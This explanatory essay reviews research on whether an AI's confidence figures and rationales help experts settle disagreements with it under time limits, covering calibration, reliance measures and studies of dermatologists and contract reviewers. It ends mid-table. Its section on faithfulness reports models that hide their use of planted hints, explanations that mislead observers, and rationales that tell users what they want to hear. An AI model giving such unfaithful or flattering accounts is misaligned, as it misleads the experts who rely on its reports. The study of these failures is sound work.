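# Whether an AI's stated confidence and reasons help experts settle disagreements with it when time is short

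## The question, and what confidence and reasons can tell an expert

Doctors often start a patient on antibiotics before the laboratory has finished testing which drugs the bacteria resist, as Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez note in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026). Suppose a doctor judges that the usual drug will work, but an AI system with access to the same records predicts that the bacteria are resistant to it. The system reports 90% confidence and gives its reasons in two sentences about a resistant infection the patient had last year. The doctor has a few minutes to decide which answer to act on, and the laboratory result will come too late to help.

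Decision support systems are AI systems that offer an answer and leave the decision to a person. Many also give a confidence figure and a rationale. A confidence figure is the probability, or a label such as "low", that the AI attaches to its own answer. A rationale is the set of reasons shown for that answer, as prose, highlighted passages, similar examples or cited evidence. Both matter most in a disagreement case, where the expert's own first answer differs from the AI's. The question is whether a confidence figure and a rationale together help the expert pick the right answer in such a case when there is no time to work through it afresh. Few experiments have combined experts, confidence figures, rationales and a time limit, so an answer has to draw on studies that had only some of them.

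### What a confidence figure is worth in a disagreement

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). But calibration is an average over all cases, and it may not hold for the cases where an expert disagrees with the model, because those are not typical.

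Suppose an AI is right on 90% of questions with two possible answers, such as resistant or not resistant, an expert is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, the AI is right and the expert wrong in 18 (0.9 × 0.2), while the expert is right and the AI wrong in 8 (0.1 × 0.8). The AI is therefore right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69%. A perfectly calibrated confidence of 90% overstates the AI's reliability by about 20 percentage points in these cases, which are the ones where the expert most needs to know it. If the AI were right 97% of the time, it would be right in 89% of disagreements.

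In general, if a is the AI's chance of being right and e the expert's, then in a disagreement:

odds that the AI is right = (a / (1 − a)) ÷ (e / (1 − e))

In the example the AI's odds are 9 to 1 and the expert's are 4 to 1, so the AI's answer leads by 9 to 4. The formula also works for a single case, with a and e as each side's calibrated confidence in that case, provided the two rest on separate evidence and neither answer was likelier to begin with. For an expert who would put only 60% on the first answer, the AI's 90% is then worth 86%. For an expert who would put 95% on it, the same 90% is worth 32%, and the first answer should stand. (With more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong in different ways. That pulls the AI's share in the 90/80 example down to 64% at the lowest.)

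The same arithmetic shows how much improvement is possible. The expert alone gets 80 cases right out of 100. An expert who always deferred to the AI would get 90 right, and one who chose correctly in every disagreement would get 98, since both are wrong in only two cases. A confidence figure and a rationale can therefore add at most eight correct cases to what the expert would get by always deferring.

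All this assumes independent errors, and in practice an expert and an AI may well stumble over the same difficult cases, or read the same misleading record. If s is the share of cases that both get wrong, the odds become ((1 − e) − s) ÷ ((1 − a) − s). For the 90/80 pair this gives:

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
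| 0% | 30% | 67% | 0% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 6% |
| 8% | 14% | 86% | 9% |

When an expert and an AI tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and when they do disagree, the more accurate one deserves more weight. But when they agree, they are more often both wrong, and nothing prompts a second look.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tried this kind of weighing with real experts. They used the answers of 171 neuroscientists, who had judged which of two versions of a research abstract reported the true result and rated their own confidence. Three of Meta's Llama 2 models judged the same abstracts. The researchers then fitted a formula that adds up each side's confidence, counted as plus or minus depending on its answer and weighted by how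 reliable that side had been. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert to any combination of models raised accuracy. The researchers attribute this to confidence that rose with accuracy and to experts and models making errors on different items. The study included no rationales, and the formula settled the disagreements, so it shows how much confidence ratings can improve accuracy but not what a person would do with them.

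A person may do worse than the formula even with perfectly calibrated figures. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that in some situations, every decision rule in which the expert trusts the AI more when its figure is higher falls short of the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated. This happens because the expert often knows things the AI does not. A figure that is right on average across all the expert's levels of confidence can be wrong among the cases where the expert is, say, fairly sure, and in those cases the AI may even be right less often when its figure is higher. They propose calibrating the AI's figures separately within each level of the expert's own confidence.

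Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2026) add that the AI's figures are easier to learn from when the chance of an outcome never falls as the expert and the AI grow more confident of it. The expert then needs to learn only one cut-off on the AI's figure for each level of their own confidence. With five levels of personal confidence and ten possible AI figures, that is five cut-offs instead of up to fifty separate combinations.

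### How a confidence figure comes about

A language model scores every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the model's confidence. Raw probabilities are often too high, and the standard correction is temperature scaling. The developer divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and picks the temperature that brings the probabilities closest to actual accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. If one of two options leads by 4 points, its raw probability is 98%; at a temperature of 4.1 it is 73%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, arrived at that temperature for OpenAI's GPT-4o on four-option factual questions,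 64% of which it got right. The correction doesn't change how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't fix this problem in a model that is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Some providers do not release these probabilities. A developer can instead ask the model the same question several times and use the share of identical answers as its confidence, so nine identical answers in ten runs would give 90%. The expert has to wait for all ten runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still score 100%.

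The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number along with its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces this number to a value that the model computes while generating the answer and retrieves when asked for the number. That value carries information beyond the token probabilities, but small models make poor use of it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that their output probabilities separate right from wrong answers considerably better than their stated confidence does.

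### Whether stated confidence is calibrated

The evidence on larger models is mixed, largely because the match between their confidence and their accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models showed the same pattern as people: nearly all were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, but they were overconfident on hard ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average, though the true chance of being right was under 10%.

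*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from its accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam the difference was about 51 points, although average stated confidence was similar on the two tests (94% against 89%). Cases that divide a competent expert from a capable AI probably tend to be hard. A vendor's calibration result on a routine mix of cases would then overstate how reliable the AI's stated confidence is in a dispute.

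Some recent models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing blindly among four options with 25% stated confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than blind guessing. The worst by far, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also among the newest, so an expert cannot infer good calibration from a recent release date.

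More reasoning before the answer does not reliably help either. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 scored better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from the UN climate panel's reports and asked how confident the panel's scientists had been in each. Here, by contrast, longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident about the science. Access to search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 49% to 89%, but the search may have found the scientists' labels, which are public.

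A badly calibrated figure can still be useful if higher figures go with better answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. On the 87 that survived an audit, the average forecast was 62%, but the model resolved nine, or 10%. Yet a conjecture that it resolved had a higher forecast than one that it did not about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model made these forecasts before attempting problems at the edge of mathematics, so they are little evidence about a 90% given beside a diagnosis. They do show that a model can be far too confident overall and still tend to give higher figures to the problems it goes on to solve. An expert who has seen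 many of a system's figures might learn to give its 90% more weight than its 60%, even if neither matches how often the system is right.

A model may also fail to act on the confidence it states. Wang and colleagues gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only above 91% confidence; with a penalty of 100, only above 99%. The models almost never abstained, whatever confidence they stated, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence changed almost nothing. Scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied the right cut-off to the stated figures, so the figures held information that the models' choices did not reflect.

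Kumaran and colleagues report something close to the opposite. They altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence, and it abstained on 67% of questions at the low-confidence end and 7% at the high-confidence end. GPT-4o and other models also abstained more as the researchers raised a confidence cut-off named in the instructions. The two results may be compatible, because Kumaran and colleagues' instructions gave the models a cut-off or a plain warning against errors, while Wang and colleagues left the models to work out a cut-off from a penalty. Either way, an expert has to look at the AI's stated confidence, because the fact that it answered is only weak evidence that its confidence is high.

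### Where a rationale comes from, and whether it reflects what produced the answer

For systems that classify cases from a table of features, separate tools produce the rationale. One tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around the case and shows which features matter most. Another, SHAP, averages each feature's contribution over all combinations of the others. A language model writes its own rationale, either as reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or as an explanation alongside it. It generates this text token by token, like any other, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the text describes what led to the answer.

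Researchers call a rationale faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the relevant information in the question reaches the answer through the written reasoning when that reasoning is faithful. In unfaithful reasoning, the information bypasses the text, which can still look plausible. One check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

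Another check is to plant a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. Its review of the evidence finds reasoning models more faithful than other models, though far from perfect.

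Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly different case, such as the same heart patient at another age. The observers were other language models. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy. For example, if an observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to carry straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures.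 When the sexes were swapped, its answer was to swerve.

A doctor with a few minutes left may not need a faithful rationale. If the rationale mentions last year's resistant infection and the patient's record confirms it, that is evidence about the bacteria, even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. Faithfulness matters when the expert uses the rationale to judge the AI, for example to check whether it considered a drug allergy or whether its 90% confidence is based on a misread date. Under a deadline, a rationale that names a checkable fact is therefore more useful than one that only describes a line of thought.

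### The case for showing both

An expert can use the AI's confidence figure to judge how much to doubt, and its rationale to decide what to check. In the odds formula, the figure supplies a, and the rationale can change e. Suppose the doctor was 80% confident in the first answer but had overlooked last year's infection. Checking the infection might lower that confidence to 50%, and the AI's 90% would then count in full. If the record shows that the infection belonged to another patient, the doctor can disregard the 90% because it has lost its basis. The doctor could make neither correction from the figure alone, and could not tell from the rationale alone whether the answer was a close call.

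Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, build a proposal on this division of labour and add a third element, counterfactuals. They imagine two hikers who disagree about which path to take at a crossroads. One knows the terrain, and the other knows only the navigation equipment. Before changing course, the hiker who knows the terrain would want the other's reasons, degree of confidence, and a counterfactual account of how the advice would change if the facts were different. Dorsch and Moll want decision support to supply all three. For the doctor, the display might read "resistant, 90%, because of last year's infection; without that infection, 40%". The counterfactual shows how much the prediction depends on a single fact, and so which fact to check when there is time to check only one.

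They limit the proposal to cases where the system's predictions can be explained in human terms and reliable confidence scores are available. The evidence above on hard questions shows how hard the second condition is to meet. Their support also comes largely from experiments in which non-experts guessed people's incomes. Much of it concerns how far participants trusted the system or switched to its answer, rather than whether they switched when the system was right. In one such experiment, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), confidence scores helped participants match their trust to the system's reliability but did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. The model was unsure about the same cases that people found hard, which is another example of the problem of shared errors.

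Dorsch and Moll argue for pairing confidence figures with reasons. They cite Ma and colleagues (2023), who found that people over-relied on the AI, following it when it was wrong, if they saw a confidence figure alone before answering. Other research they cite found that people with little knowledge of the subject anchored on the figure. They expect experts to be less susceptible, a conjecture that experiments with experts can test.

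### The case against

An expert can read a confidence figure in a second, but a rationale takes longer, and under a deadline that time comes out of the expert's own examination of the case. Full reasoning traces are impractical under these conditions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) studied small Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems and measured how much each reasoning step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. With the models' thinking mode on, traces ran to hundreds of steps and sometimes more than a thousand, and few of the steps mattered. It was hard to tell which ones from the wording. In one trace, two steps suggested in almost the same words that there might be an error; one made no difference, and the other raised the chance of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces picked out the important steps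 better than a crude baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. A developer can show a short summary instead, but the summary is also generated text, and its connection to the answer is uncertain.

The deeper objection is that reasons can persuade without informing. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns of coherent but misleading rationales that arise from bias, invented facts, or a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A rationale that makes the expert readier to switch whether or not the AI is right doesn't help the expert decide which answer should stand.

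Overall accuracy can hide this. In the 90/80 example, if the expert switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements, the final answer is right in 85 cases out of 100. If a persuasive but uninformative rationale raises switching to 70%, whether the AI is right or wrong, the total rises to 87. It rises because the AI is more accurate than the expert, who is still no better at telling its good advice from its bad. If the AI were less accurate than the expert, the same rationale would lower the total. To distinguish persuasion from information, an experiment has to measure separately how often experts switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often they keep their own when it is wrong.

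## How help in a disagreement is measured

An experiment can count switches only if it records what the expert thought before seeing the AI's answer. Most researchers therefore have participants study a case and answer alone, then see the AI's output and give a final answer. Psychologists developed this design, the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, chose between two predictions and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI's prediction with a prose explanation, and answered and rated their confidence again.

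*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice in the right cases. Twenty of the studies used the two-answer design. Twenty also had novices as participants, so most of the evidence from these measures concerns people with no expertise in the task.

### Why a single final answer is not enough

When experts answer only once, with the AI's answer already on the screen, their answers alone don't show how often the AI misled them. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases and the expert gives the same wrong answer in 40 of them. The AI misled the experts five times if they would have made 35 of those mistakes anyway, but 35 times if they would have made only five. A comparison group working without the AI can show the average difference, but not which experts changed their minds or in which cases.

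Asking experts for a first answer changes their behaviour, though. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some had to answer before seeing an image-recognition system's output, while the others saw it from the start. The system gave an answer and a confidence figure for each finding, but no rationale. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. They took about as long as the others. The two-answer design may therefore understate how readily experts follow an AI whose answer they see from the start.

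### The measures

With two possible answers, a case can go eight ways, because the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. In four of the eight, the first answer and the advice coincide. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases reveal nothing about reliance, since a person who ends up agreeing with the AI may simply have kept their own view. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave them out and build two rates from the other four:

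correct switching rate = wrong first answers changed to the right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right AI advice

correct holding rate = right first answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong AI advice

Schemmer and colleagues call the first relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the second relative self-reliance (RSR). An expert who always switches scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who never switches scores the reverse. Only an expert who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both.

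In the researchers' own experiment, 199 laypeople judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. The classifier gave no confidence figures, and the researchers mention no time limit. Highlighting the words behind the classifier's answer raised correct switching from 30% to 39%. Correct holding fell from 72% to 69%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people switch more often. But their estimates of holding were uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so they could easily have missed a small drop.

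Medical researchers call it a negative consultation when wrong advice overturns a right answer. As a share of the cases where this could happen, the rate is 100% minus the correct holding rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among pathology experts and cites earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. Such figures are hard to compare unless the researchers state what they divided by. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the first answer and the assisted one, so some of the changes may reflect an expert's own inconsistency.

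Some common measures don't depend on whether the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. An expert who switches in half of all disagreements may have switched only when the AI was right, or only when it was wrong. The paper also gives accuracy within initial disagreements, which measures success but combines switching and keeping one's own answer in one number.

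For numerical estimates, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees 50% from the AI and settles on 40% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent. The measure can give extreme values when the first two estimates are close. If the expert's first estimate is 48%, the AI's is 50% and the expert's final one is 44%, the weight is −2. If the first two are equal, it is undefined. Many researchers cut values off at 0 and 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. The weight also doesn't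 show whether the expert moved towards the truth.

Complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is hard to achieve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people assisted by AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. An aid that doesn't achieve complementarity can still be worth having if the law or professional rules require a person to decide and the aid makes that person more accurate.

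Decision time matters because an aid that adds two correct answers per hundred cases but doubles the time per case may be useless on a busy ward. If experts rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can check whether the experts switch answers mainly when they are unsure, as they should. A second rating after the final answer can show whether the aid makes experts more confident without making them more accurate.

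### Persuading and informing

Take 200 disagreements in which either the expert or the AI is right. Without an aid, the expert's correct switching rate is 30% and correct holding rate 85%. With the aid, switching rises to 60% and holding falls to 65%. The number of correct final answers is then:

correct answers = switching rate × cases where the AI is right + holding rate × cases where the expert is right

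| | AI right in 120 of 200 | AI right in 60 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 104 | 137 |
| With the aid | 124 | 127 |
| Always keeping the first answer | 80 | 140 |
| Always switching | 120 | 60 |

With the same effect on the expert, the aid adds 20 correct answers in one setting and removes 10 in the other. It breaks even when it adds as many correct answers as it removes. If p is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, this happens when 30 × p = 20 × (1 − p), so p is 40%. The aid would therefore appear to succeed in a trial with an accurate AI and fail in a trial with a poor one.

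This aid mostly makes the expert more willing to switch to the AI's answer. It raises switching by 30 percentage points when the AI is right and by 20 points when the AI is wrong. An aid that only persuaded would raise both by the same amount, say 25 points, and would break even when the AI was right in 50% of disagreements. An aid that informs makes experts switch more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong, so it improves the result whatever the AI's accuracy.

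Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two effects by splitting the shortfall from the best achievable result into reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that an ideal decision-maker could get all 200 disagreements right, and that the AI is right in 120. Without the aid, the expert switches 48 times (36 rightly, 12 wrongly) and makes 96 errors. If those 48 switches were perfectly chosen, the expert would get 128 answers right, so 72 of the errors are reliance loss and 24 are discrimination loss. With the aid, the expert switches 100 times, and perfect choices would give 180 correct answers. Reliance loss drops to 20, but discrimination loss rises to 56.

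The real benchmark is usually lower than 200, because it is the best result a rational person could reach with the information available. Using this benchmark addresses a weakness of the switching and holding rates. An expert who reasonably adopts an answer with a 90% chance of being right will sometimes be wrong, and the holding rate counts that as a failure. The holding rate also counts a close call the same as a reckless switch. The two rates still work well for comparing one display with another on the same cases.

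In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the effect of adding detail to an AI's advice looks very much like persuasion. They asked 240 laypeople whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right in exactly 75% of the cases the researchers chose. The displays showed no confidence figures. Participants gave only a final answer, so the results measure how often they agreed with the AI, not how often they switched to its answer. The plainest display gave only the AI's verdict. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with written reasons for each. Participants who saw the fullest display followed right advice more often (77% against 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). Their accuracy was 67%, against 62% with the plainest display, but they would have reached 75% by always agreeing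 with the AI. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 56% with either display.

The effect of the written reasons on their own is less clear. They raised agreement with right advice from 70% to 75%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40% to 38%, a drop that could be due to chance. As far as the data could show, the reasons increased agreement about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the higher accuracy as evidence that the reasons help people spot errors.

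### Dermatologists who rarely switched

The two rates look quite different among experts. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 online study in which 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, judged 24 images of skin lesions. For each lesion, they set a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), saw where a simulated AI had placed its marker, and could then move their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions, chosen at random. The AI's marker looked like a confidence figure, but its distance from the end of the scale was random, so it didn't indicate which answers to trust. The AI gave no reasons for its answers, and the researchers mention no time limit.

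| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |

The correct switching rate was 139 out of 1,384, or 10%, and the correct holding rate was 487 out of 569, or 86%. The 82 negative consultations were 14% of the cases where one could occur, but only 1.5% of all cases.

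The main problem in this experiment was under-reliance on the AI. These dermatologists kept a wrong answer against correct advice about 15 times as often as they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice. The AI was right in 71% of the disagreements, close to the 68% that the first section's odds formula gives for independent errors, but the final answer was right in only 32% of them. Overall accuracy rose by about one point, to 65%, whereas always following the AI would have given 79%. An aid that only persuaded the dermatologists to follow the AI more often would therefore have raised accuracy.

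The size of the problem is less certain, partly because of how answers were scored. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was clearly on the correct side, above 60 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one, so some "wrong" first answers were actually undecided. The rule also made it easier to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right, because a right answer became wrong as soon as the slider entered the middle zone, while an answer on the wrong side had to cross the whole zone to become right. This may explain why the dermatologists changed their answers in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right, but in only 10% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. They did slightly better by weight of advice, moving only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's advice in both cases but a little further when it was right.

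The participants also had little cause to take the advice seriously, because they had no experience with the system, no patient to treat and no reasons to examine. Many probably believed they were more than 80% accurate themselves, in which case keeping their own answer made sense to them. Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the system less and switched less, although experience was not significantly correlated with accuracy. Those who reported more trust in the system had higher correct switching rates and lower correct holding rates, which is the same pattern as persuasion.

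In another 546 cases the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong at first, and the final answer was right in only three. Neither rate includes these cases, so researchers should report overall accuracy as well. Otherwise they will miss any harm from an AI that confirms its users' mistakes.

### What a sound test needs

To find out what reasons add, an experiment has to compare an AI that shows its confidence and its reasons with one that shows only its confidence. If the comparison is with an AI that shows neither, any benefit from the confidence figure will be counted as a benefit of the reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made the first comparison with crowd workers, who classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from RoBERTa, a language model of that time. They chose cases on which people and the AI were about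 equally accurate, so that the two together might do better than either alone. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words behind its answer highlighted got 88%.

The cleanest design varies confidence and reasons separately, so that some experts see only the AI's answer, some see its answer and confidence, some see its answer and reasons, and some see all three. This can show whether reasons work differently when the expert also sees a confidence figure. For example, reasons might persuade experts to accept a doubtful answer when shown alone, but prompt a useful check when shown with a low confidence figure.

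Experimenters should also assign time limits at random. Experts who choose their own pace are likely to spend longer on difficult cases, so comparing their quick decisions with their slow ones would confuse the effect of time with the effect of difficulty. If everyone has the same limit, the experiment can show whether the aid helps under that limit, but not whether extra time would change how much it helps. Time spent reading the AI's reasons should count toward the limit, as it would on a ward.

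Such an experiment needs many disagreements, and an accurate AI produces few in which the expert should hold firm. In the first section's 90/80 example, these make up only eight in every hundred cases, so an expert who works through 40 cases would encounter about three. Researchers can select more cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues did this with a classifier that was normally 86% accurate but was wrong on half of the reviews they selected. This improves the estimate of the holding rate, but overall accuracy in the experiment no longer reflects how the system would perform in normal use.

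Finally, the researchers have to know which answers are correct. Suppose the AI is right in half of the disagreements and, with an aid, the true rates are 60% for correct switching and 65% for correct holding. If 10% of the answers that the researchers treat as correct are wrong, at random, the measured rates will be 57.5% and 62.5%, and the expert will look worse at telling good advice from bad. Such errors are probably more common in the cases that divide experts. Fogliato and colleagues took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as correct, but agreement among those radiologists was weak (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. The answers treated as correct are also doubtful in the contract-review experiment in the next section. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only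 unambiguous reviews, but this left out the kind of case that people argue about. A later laboratory result, like the one in the antibiotic example, is better than either approach because it can settle even a case on which experts disagree.

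## Contract reviewers with seven minutes per question

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, University of Utah, 2024) reports an experiment that combined trained people, a confidence figure, reasons and a time limit. The participants had legal and administrative training and judged claims about non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which a party promises to keep information secret. The AI, Flan-T5-3B, is now outdated. This Google language model was small even for 2024, and it gave its reasons as highlighted words or training examples, not as prose.

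No later study of legal review under a time limit seems to have shown reviewers both a confidence figure and reasons. *ContraVis (2026)* describes a tool that shows evidence and explanations for contradictions in contracts, but three legal experts judged the tool by questionnaire, which provides little evidence about accuracy.

### The task and the AI

The contracts came from ContractNLI, a 2021 collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements. For each contract, the reader has to decide whether the text supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements. One of the statements is that the party receiving confidential information may copy some of it in some circumstances. The test set has 123 contracts, which makes 2,091 judgments in total.

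The researchers scored people and the AI by F1, which combines precision and recall for each label. Precision is the share of answers with that label that are right. Recall is the share of cases that should get the label and do.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Flan-T5 was right 69% of the time when it answered "contradicts", and it found 83% of the contradictions, for an F1 of 75%. It scored 93% on statements that follow from the contract and 90% on those not mentioned. Pooled over all three labels, F1 equals accuracy as long as every case gets exactly one answer.

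The researchers had fine-tuned Flan-T5, or trained it further, on ContractNLI's own examples, and it got 89% of the test judgments right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested ten recent models on the same 2,091 judgments, and all of them scored lower. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 83% right, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 82%. Flan-T5 probably had an advantage because it had learned from examples how ContractNLI's annotators distinguish a contract that contradicts a statement from one that doesn't address it.

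### What the participants did

The researchers hired people through Prolific, an online recruitment site. They looked for fluent English speakers who had a degree in administration and law and worked in legal functions. About a quarter failed an entrance test on reading contracts. Those who passed had relevant training but were not necessarily contract lawyers.

Each participant worked through up to six contracts. They first had three minutes to answer a simple multiple-choice question about the text, as an attention check. They then had seven minutes to judge one statement. After a random delay of 30 to 70 seconds, they could press a button to reveal the AI's answer and its confidence figure. They could not move on until 90 seconds had passed. The researchers chose the button, delay and minimum time to make people think before they relied on the AI.

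A typical contract had about 1,650 words and would take six minutes to read at the speed the researchers assume. Participants took 212 seconds on average, about half the time allowed, so many probably searched for a relevant clause instead of reading everything. Everyone had the same limit, so the experiment cannot show how more or less time would have affected the results.

All five conditions offered the AI's answer and confidence figure:

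- The baseline offered nothing more.
- The role condition asked participants to imagine themselves as a paralegal assistant in a corporate law firm. It showed them a fictional record of their past mistakes and let them answer "I don't know".
- The feedback condition added a message after each decision about its consequences for the client, such as a lawsuit after a wrong answer.
- The highlights condition also included the role and the feedback. After giving a first answer, participants could see the contract with the most important 5%, 10% or 20% of its words highlighted, and then answered again. The highlighting method scores each word by how strongly it affects the model's output.
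- The training-examples condition worked the same way, but the second screen showed the three training cases that had most influenced the AI's answer, with their own highlights.

Participants in this experiment could reveal the AI's answer before giving their first answer, so their first answers can't be treated as unaided. The researchers considered asking for three answers: one alone, one with the AI's answer and one with the explanation. They decided against it because they thought it would tire people and make them less willing to change their minds by the third answer. As a result, the experiment's data can't be used to calculate the correct switching and holding rates described in the previous section.

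### What the explanations changed

| Condition | F1 points below the AI alone | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI answers revealed, out of 6 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% | 3.8 | not offered |
| Role | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% | 3.3 | 3.3% |
| Feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% | 3.6 | 1.7% |
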